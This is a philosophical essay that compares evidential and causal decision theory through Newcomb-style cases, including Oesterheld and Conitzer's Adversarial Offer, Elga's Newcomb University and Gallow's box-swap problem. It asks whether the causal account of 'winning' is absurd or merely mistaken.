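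An advocate of EDT can still say that we should compare only prisoners who have seen a dim red light, and that payers do better among those. So Bales's deadlock remains. The case is damaging because this comparison looks foolish when the captors torture just as many payers as non-payers and the payers have also lost money. Isaacs and Levinstein themselves say that the strongest argument against a sensible decision theory makes its idea of the best choice "seem foolish". Such an argument appeals to our judgment about a case, which the number of victims supports but could not replace.

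They acknowledge that EDT might be amended to permit only choices that still look best to someone who is sure she will make them, and that John would then plausibly keep his dollar. But they doubt that the amendment is worth having, because it sometimes forbids every available option.

Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, also uses memory loss against EDT. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake someone once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory of the first waking. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Some philosophers had argued that people who stay 50% confident of heads on waking could avoid accepting such bets by adopting EDT, but Conitzer describes a variant of the problem in which, he argues, followers of EDT still accept them.

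### Being poor and not caring

Nobody infers from these cases that followers of EDT don't care how they fare. John pays because he dreads torture. The player in Newcomb Coin Toss gives up $2,000 because she expects to lose more if she keeps it. Both want what other people want, and a critic who thinks they choose badly will blame how they use evidence. Two-boxers should be judged the same way. Leaving with $1,000 when others leave with $1,000,000 doesn't by itself show that they don't care about money, even if the difference was foreseeable.

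A one-boxer can reply that two-boxers want the money but try to get it in the wrong way. She is then accusing them of irrationality, and no longer making a claim about what they want or what they mean by "winning". To support that accusation, she needs a standard for judging acts.

Comparing results across more problems would not provide a neutral standard. Weatherson thinks that for almost any two theories, someone can devise a case in which the followers of one do better on average, so the result of a tally would depend on which problems it included. Evidence that two-boxers don't care about money would have to come from choices where the theories agree, such as ordinary gambles. Nozick observed that one-boxers and two-boxers can choose exactly alike in those cases.

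## What would show that a definition of winning is absurd

In the comments on *Why one-box?*, PhilosophyStudent allowed that the two-boxer's account of winning might be false, but thought it would take work to show this because the account is not obviously absurd.

A definition can be false without being absurd. Suppose someone says that the winner of a chess game is the player who captures the most pieces. That is false, since a player can give checkmate after losing most of her own pieces, but captures usually help, and a beginner could easily believe it. Now suppose someone says that the winner is whoever plays the opening moves in a certain book. Nobody who understands chess could believe that, because a player could meet the definition and lose every game. One counterexample is enough to show that a definition is false, but a critic who calls it absurd has to show that it is unconnected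 to what people want when they want to win.

### Who has to prove what

Another commenter, whom a later comment identifies as the AI researcher Paul Christiano, thought CDT's defenders had the burden of explaining "why it isn't crazy". He knew of no serious argument for CDT, whereas he thought EDT had simple arguments in its favor and that a sophisticated version of it led to good outcomes.

Christiano found the dominance argument unpersuasive because the same reasoning leads to the wrong choice in a prisoner's dilemma against a mirror. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Someone who plays against her own reflection should cooperate, since the reflection always makes the same move. A causal decision theorist will say that the player's move causes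 the reflection's move, whereas a choice in Newcomb's problem doesn't cause Omega's prediction. Christiano expected this answer and asked why causal connections should get special treatment.

He was asking for a reason to accept CDT, which anyone who recommends the theory should give. PhilosophyStudent was discussing the accusation that CDT's followers define winning absurdly, and people who make that accusation should give reasons too. If nobody ever found a good argument for CDT, we would have no reason to follow it, but we still wouldn't know that its followers' definition of winning is absurd.

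The five questions below are the author's own way of ordering objections and replies that appear separately in the literature.

1. Does the definition rank outcomes perversely?
2. Could someone use it to approve any conduct at all?
3. Did its defenders invent it for this problem, or do people already use it to tell luck from skill?
4. Does it lead its holder to a loss that she can foresee by her own reckoning?
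5. Does it approve conduct that nobody could accept?

Two-boxers agree with their critics about which agents win, so we need to test the two-boxers' rule that a decision deserves credit for what it causes. We can call this rule causal credit. EDT instead credits a decision with what it is evidence for, which we can call evidential credit.

### Ranking outcomes

Defining winning by causal credit would be perverse if it made people prefer more credit to more money. Anyone who ranked outcomes by how much money their act contributed would rather be a two-boxer with $1,000 than a one-boxer with $1,000,000.

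Two-boxers use contributions only to choose between acts, not to rank outcomes, and they would still rather have the million. Followers of EDT put the same values on the outcomes, so neither rule involves a perverse ranking.

### The cliff

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky compared two-boxers to people who jump off a cliff and then say that those who stayed put had an unfair advantage. If causal credit allowed that excuse, it would allow any excuse, because people who do badly can always say that others were different from the start.

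But causal credit counts against jumping. We measure what jumping contributes by comparing it with staying put for the same person at the same cliff. She dies if she jumps and lives if she doesn't. The people who stayed put were disposed to stay, but that disposition saved them only by stopping them from jumping. A habitual jumper who stays put on a whim is just as safe. By contrast, a habitual two-boxer who takes one box on a whim that Omega didn't foresee will find it empty.

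Yudkowsky's warning would apply to someone who defined winning as following an approved method of reasoning. If the method recommended jumping, jumping would count as winning. But causal credit doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. Someone who takes both boxes because her hand slips gains the same $1,000 as someone who takes them after reading Lewis.

Someone can more easily excuse her choice when each act is better in a different state, as in the envelope game. Weatherson counts four verdicts among causal decision theorists on such problems, one of which permits either choice, so she could pick a causal theory that permits what she already wanted to do. But no causal theory permits jumping, because they all rule out an act that is worse than the alternative in every state.

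Evidential credit also condemns jumping, since learning that one is about to jump is terrible news.

### Luck and skill

People assigned credit by causation long before philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s, largely because of Newcomb's problem. That history is a reason to doubt that the rule was invented to excuse two-boxing, as a critic may suspect. Courts ask whether an injury would have happened but for what the defendant did. A coach who wants to know how much a new technique helped a sprinter allows for the tailwind. Gallow's Chloe reasons the same way when she refuses to credit an heir's fortune to his investments.

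One commenter on *Why one-box?* traced CDT to a similar everyday concern. People wanted a theory that would not tell them to bring about things that merely accompany good outcomes, for example by whitening their teeth to avoid lung cancer.

Another commenter, who favored one-boxing, imagined an observer who watches people play Newcomb's problem but doesn't know the rules. The observer would see two-boxers' choices earning them money and one-boxers' choices earning them nothing. A one-boxer would look like a lunatic with bizarrely good luck. The commenter thought this view leaves out something important, and it may, but it is how we ordinarily separate luck from skill.

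Christiano argued that people find CDT appealing because, in the environment humans live in, their decisions have only causal effects, so CDT serves them well. It is also simpler to use than EDT, which gives bad results to people who don't understand themselves. If he is right, people would find causal credit natural even if it gave the wrong answer about predictors, so its familiarity is poor evidence that it is true. But his explanation also implies that two-boxers did not make the rule up, because nearly everybody uses it.

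Evidential credit has some basis in ordinary practice too. We judge a poker player by her winnings over many years without working out what each bet caused, because luck tends to even out over thousands of hands. We would stop judging her this way if we learned that the dealer had been giving her better cards.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem doesn't lose any of her own money. She leaves $1,000 richer, and since she expects the opaque box to be empty, she wouldn't pay more than that to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a problem in which a follower of CDT hands over money when he could have walked away.

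In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer values each dollar equally and has no coin or other random device that she can't predict. After subtracting the price, he gets the following.

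| | Seller foresaw B1 | Seller foresaw B2 | Seller foresaw no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buys B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it holds the $3. On average, a purchase brings him:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. A follower of CDT instead uses his credence that a box is full, without treating his own choice as evidence. Let *p*₁ be his credence that the seller foresaw him buying B1, *p*₂ his credence that she foresaw him buying B2, and *p*₀ his credence that she foresaw no purchase.

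Probability that B1 is full = *p*₀ + *p*₂

Probability that B2 is full = *p*₀ + *p*₁

The three credences add up to 1, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1. At least one box must therefore have a probability of 0.5 or more of being full. By the causal formula, buying that box is worth at least:

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Buying nothing is worth $0, so CDT recommends buying a box. Before paying, the buyer knows that as soon as he has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is 75% likely to be empty and is therefore worth only 75 cents.

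This result is more troubling than the two-boxer's poverty. Two-boxers can say that the million was never available to them, but the buyer could have kept his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that anyone can make a theory look bad by paying people not to follow it, but that this can't make its followers give up money when they are free to leave. Other people also have a reason to set up this situation, since the seller makes 25 cents a sale.

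But by his own calculation, the buyer expects a gain when he chooses. The average of −$0.25 uses probabilities conditional on what he buys, and CDT doesn't use those to choose an act. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognize that the two sides disagree about what to expect, so they extend the case to produce a certain loss.

### Paying to avoid the offer

In the extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she won't make the offer if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay. He knows all the rules and can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

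The buyer knows on Monday that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, though he may not know which one. His Tuesday purchase is not yet up to him, so he estimates its result as an outside observer would, and he himself expects to lose $0.25. The fee is only $0.20, so CDT recommends paying it. He loses 20 cents for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a Dutch book because the loss is certain. Someone might object that a proper Dutch book doesn't allow the bookmaker to know more than the victim. They answer that a third person could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller would never need to look inside.

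The buyer does not go wrong by paying the fee on Monday. It is worth paying because CDT will recommend the purchase on Tuesday. A person who followed EDT on Monday would also pay it if she expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. So would the buyer's wife, if she shared his bank account and the seller asked her on Monday instead of him.

### What causal decision theorists can reply

The seller can profit from predictions only slightly better than chance, which answers the defense that nobody could predict a follower of CDT well enough. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will buy, she can put $2.10 in the other one. CDT still recommends buying, because the causal formula values at least one box at half of $2.10, or $1.05. The buyer then loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human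 opponents and had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. The seller could also predict a computer program perfectly if she had its code, so the defense would imply that no such program can follow CDT.

Letting the buyer toss a coin to choose a box only partly helps. CDT never ranks tossing a coin above buying the better box, so a buyer can follow CDT without ever tossing one. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if she sees a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose, so CDT would recommend choosing without it.

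A causal decision theorist could instead say that CDT was never meant for situations like Adversarial Offer, so doing badly there doesn't count against it. But Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists use to show what is distinctive about CDT. She would need a reason to exclude Adversarial Offer while keeping Newcomb's problem.

She could also accept the recommendations. Most decision theorists don't mind that CDT recommends committing to one-boxing before the prediction but two-boxing after it, because the agent can no longer influence the box's contents once the prediction is made. EDT's advice also changes once the agent has seen what is in transparent boxes. But between Monday and Tuesday the buyer neither loses influence nor learns anything new, since the seller has already made her prediction. The only change is whether he treats the purchase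 as something to forecast or something to decide. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it odd to accept Dutch book arguments when they support maximizing expected utility but ignore them here.

Other replies change the theory, for example by requiring that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to an agent who knows she will make it. No option in Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. If the buyer knew he would buy one box, he would prefer the other, and if he knew he would buy nothing, he would think both boxes were probably full and would prefer to buy one.

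Schwarz gives a related answer in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He thinks a rational choice must maximize expected utility by the agent's credences at the time of choice, not by those she had before deliberating. On this view, the buyer can't rationally choose any of the three options and should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit, has no reason to pay on Monday, and would even do better than a follower of EDT.

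If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and indecision isn't stable either. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, and he sees no appeal in the view that buying is right. He could also understand someone saying that rationality doesn't settle the matter. On that view, a person who expects to buy a box anyway has good reason to pay the 20 cents. Schwarz denies that CDT would then be recommending both steps of a losing plan, since it never approved the purchase. But this version of CDT either gives the buyer no advice on Tuesday or relies on an intuition that the theory doesn't explain.

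Another proposal is that the buyer should do on Tuesday what he would have committed himself to on Monday. Buying nothing beats paying the fee, so he refuses both offers. This doesn't help in the one-day version, where there is no earlier decision. It can also make trivial choices matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she must follow the policy she would have chosen before her first decision, she should one-box, because on Thursday she could still have influenced the scan. If she had no decision to make about a peppermint, her first decision would come after the scan, so she should two-box.

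Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider letting the buyer have several sets of credences instead of one. On one set B1 is probably empty, and on another B2 is. If he judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst, he buys nothing. The same rule still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set. But this approach means giving up the formula that the earlier causal theorists defended, which uses one credence for each state. The buyer would also turn down two bets even when he knows that at least one of them is favorable on any single set of credences, which some philosophers consider irrational.

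### Playing it safe

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends CDT in a similar problem, Spencer and Wells's Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. If the predictor predicted that she would take one of the boxes, it put $100 in the other. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells think the envelope is the rational choice.

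Solomon first considers whether more careful deliberation would help. In Skyrms's theory, the agent keeps adjusting how likely she is to choose each option until those probabilities stop changing. This procedure leads her away from the envelope, because at every stage at least one of the boxes looks better to her than $40.

His solution is to allow for aversion to risk. In a theory of Lara Buchak's, an option's worst outcome counts in full, but the chance of something better counts for less than its probability. Suppose the agent squares that probability, and thinks it 50% likely that the predictor foresaw the envelope and 25% likely that it foresaw each box. Box A then has a 75% chance of holding at least $50 and a 25% chance of holding $100, so it is worth:

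0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

Box B is worth the same, and she takes the envelope. Solomon doesn't insist that such caution is rational. If it isn't, a causal decision theorist can dismiss the preference for the envelope as another case of irrational caution.

The same formula can keep the buyer from buying. If each box has a 50% chance of holding $3, a purchase is worth −$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25. But the more strongly he expects to buy nothing, the more likely he should think it is that both boxes are full. Once he thinks a box has more than about a 58% chance of holding $3, the formula recommends buying it. So this degree of caution protects him only while he thinks he will probably buy. It doesn't change what orthodox CDT recommends in the original case, where the buyer is risk-neutral.

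### A harder case for Schwarz

Schwarz discusses a problem of Gallow's that he finds more puzzling than Adversarial Offer. A player takes one of three boxes. She may then pay $60 to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has foreseen which box she will take first and whether she will swap, and has filled the boxes according to which one she will end up with.

| Predicted final box | In A | In B | In C |
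|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose the player has taken A. If she is going to swap, the predictor foresaw that she would end up with B, so A holds −$100 and B holds nothing. Swapping leaves her with −$60 instead of −$100. If she is going to keep A, then A holds nothing and B holds $100, so swapping would leave her with $40 instead of nothing. CDT recommends swapping in both cases, so a player who follows it loses $60, while one who follows EDT keeps her box and breaks even.

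Schwarz defends the swap as two-boxers defend their choice in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor expected two players to start with A, the follower of EDT finds nothing in her box, while the follower of CDT finds −$100 in hers and does well to get rid of it. He admits that it seems odd to pay $60 to exchange a box when all three were equally good to begin with. With the same amounts in the boxes, the player would have been $60 better off taking B at once and keeping it.

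Evidential credit avoids this loss and the loss in Adversarial Offer, but it leads to other losses. In Viewcomb and Newcomb Coin Toss, a follower of EDT pays to remain ignorant. Like the buyer on Monday, she pays to escape a choice she expects to make badly. Her position is somewhat better than his, because looking would give her new evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein's prisoner has less excuse, since he pays only to make bad news less informative.

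### Shocks at Newcomb University

Elga's *Newcomb University* tests whether anyone could accept what these theories recommend. The outlets that shock Professor Causey have a brain scanner that predicts whether an approaching person will touch them. If the scanner predicts a touch, the outlet runs Program A. Otherwise, it runs Program B.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the outlet | An ordinary shock | A pleasant melody |
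| Doesn't touch it | A slightly worse shock, from a distance | Nothing |

Touching is better under both programs, and the outlet's program is already set by the time Causey decides. So he touches every outlet to reduce the shocks he gets, and every outlet shocks him. The visitor, Neutra, walks past without touching and feels nothing. Although Causey has never heard the melody, he tells her that it is wonderful and that she was irrational to miss it.

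One of several replies Elga lists for Causey is that people like him usually have only shocks to choose from, so choosing the milder one is no embarrassment. Opponents may answer with a different account of which outcomes are available, as Ahmed does. Causey may also be foolish to keep working in that building, or not to turn himself into someone who leaves outlets alone. But both criticisms are consistent with CDT, since moving away or changing his character would reduce the shocks.

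He can also say that the outlets look too ordinary. Readers know that touching ordinary outlets is stupid, and may react to Causey's the same way. Opponents can reply that touching ordinary outlets is stupid because people who touch them usually get shocked and people who don't usually aren't, which is also true of Causey's outlets. That reply assumes evidential credit. On the causal account, touching an ordinary outlet is stupid because it adds a shock, whereas touching one of Causey's replaces a worse shock with a milder one.

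The play would be effective ridicule if it ended there, but Neutra then visits Professor Evidentia. Evidentia wants to minimize the shocks other people receive, and she prepares to fire a stun gun at Neutra. Last week, a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire. If it predicted that she would, it left Neutra alone, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra 20 shocks.

| | Device foresaw a shock | Device foresaw no shock |
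|---|---|---|
| Evidentia fires | 1 shock in total | 21 shocks in total |
| Evidentia refrains | 0 shocks in total | 20 shocks in total |

Firing always adds a shock, but it is excellent evidence that Neutra escaped the other 20. Neutra remembers what happened last week and offers to tell Evidentia. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because either answer would make firing pointless. She would then refrain, and the device would have predicted that and shocked Neutra 20 times.

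An administrator says that the device scanned Neutra by mistake, so Neutra must decide whether to shock Evidentia. Evidentia agrees that it would be rational and kind of Neutra to shock her. She also hopes Neutra won't, because she knows what happened to her last week.

Her defenders can reply with the tickle defense, that Evidentia would notice in herself whatever the device had detected. They can also say that readers see the scene from Neutra's point of view and forget that Evidentia doesn't know what Neutra knows. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory doesn't obviously do better. By its reasoning about transparent boxes, Evidentia should fire even after Neutra has told her that nothing happened, if the device predicted how she would respond to that news.

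Neutra tells both professors that they are irrational and that surely almost everyone in their profession thinks so. They answer that many decision theorists would approve of Causey, and many would approve of Evidentia, but almost none would condemn both. The two problems differ only in details that don't matter, so anyone who thinks Causey should leave the outlets alone should also think Evidentia should fire.

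Elga agrees with the professors about this. He thinks the details of at least one of the cases mislead our intuitions, in particular because readers may not fully believe what the professors say about their devices. If there is a serious chance that the outlet is ordinary, CDT also tells Causey not to touch it. Elga concludes that each side must do more than defend its own verdict. It also needs an error theory, an explanation of why the opposing intuition is tempting but wrong.

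Some specialists accept each professor's conduct in the play, so neither professor does something that nobody could accept. Specialists' acceptance isn't strong evidence that the conduct is sensible. As *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* notes, support for two-boxing rises with philosophical training, and training can make people accept strange things. But one-boxers can't treat Causey's shocks as proof of absurdity unless they say the same about Evidentia's stun gun.

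### Absurdity or error

Causal credit ranks outcomes sensibly, counts jumping off a cliff as a bad choice, and has a long history outside Newcomb's problem. If it had failed any of these tests, critics would have some grounds for calling it absurd, because it might then have little to do with winning. Whether it favors unacceptable conduct is still disputed, and the same dispute arises for evidential credit. It does worst in cases of foreseeable loss, where orthodox CDT fails and every repair has drawbacks.

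That failure is evidence of an error rather than a redefinition of winning. The buyer pays 20 cents on Monday because he expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday. If he thought that following CDT counted as winning regardless of what happened to his money, he would have no reason to pay to avoid that loss.

Philosophers who attack CDT with cases of this kind usually conclude that it is mistaken. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a woman named Suzie must take one of two bets. She believes that she is free to take either and that past events have already determined which she will take. The argument is that CDT is false because it recommends the first bet when she should take the second. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends CDT against related cases by Ahmed and Elga, partly by treating laws of nature as predictors.

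Oesterheld and Conitzer call Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they don't think it forces everyone to give up two-boxing. Their proposal about multiple sets of credences would let the buyer keep his dollar and still take both of Newcomb's boxes. He would handle uncertainty about the boxes differently but mean the same thing by "winning."
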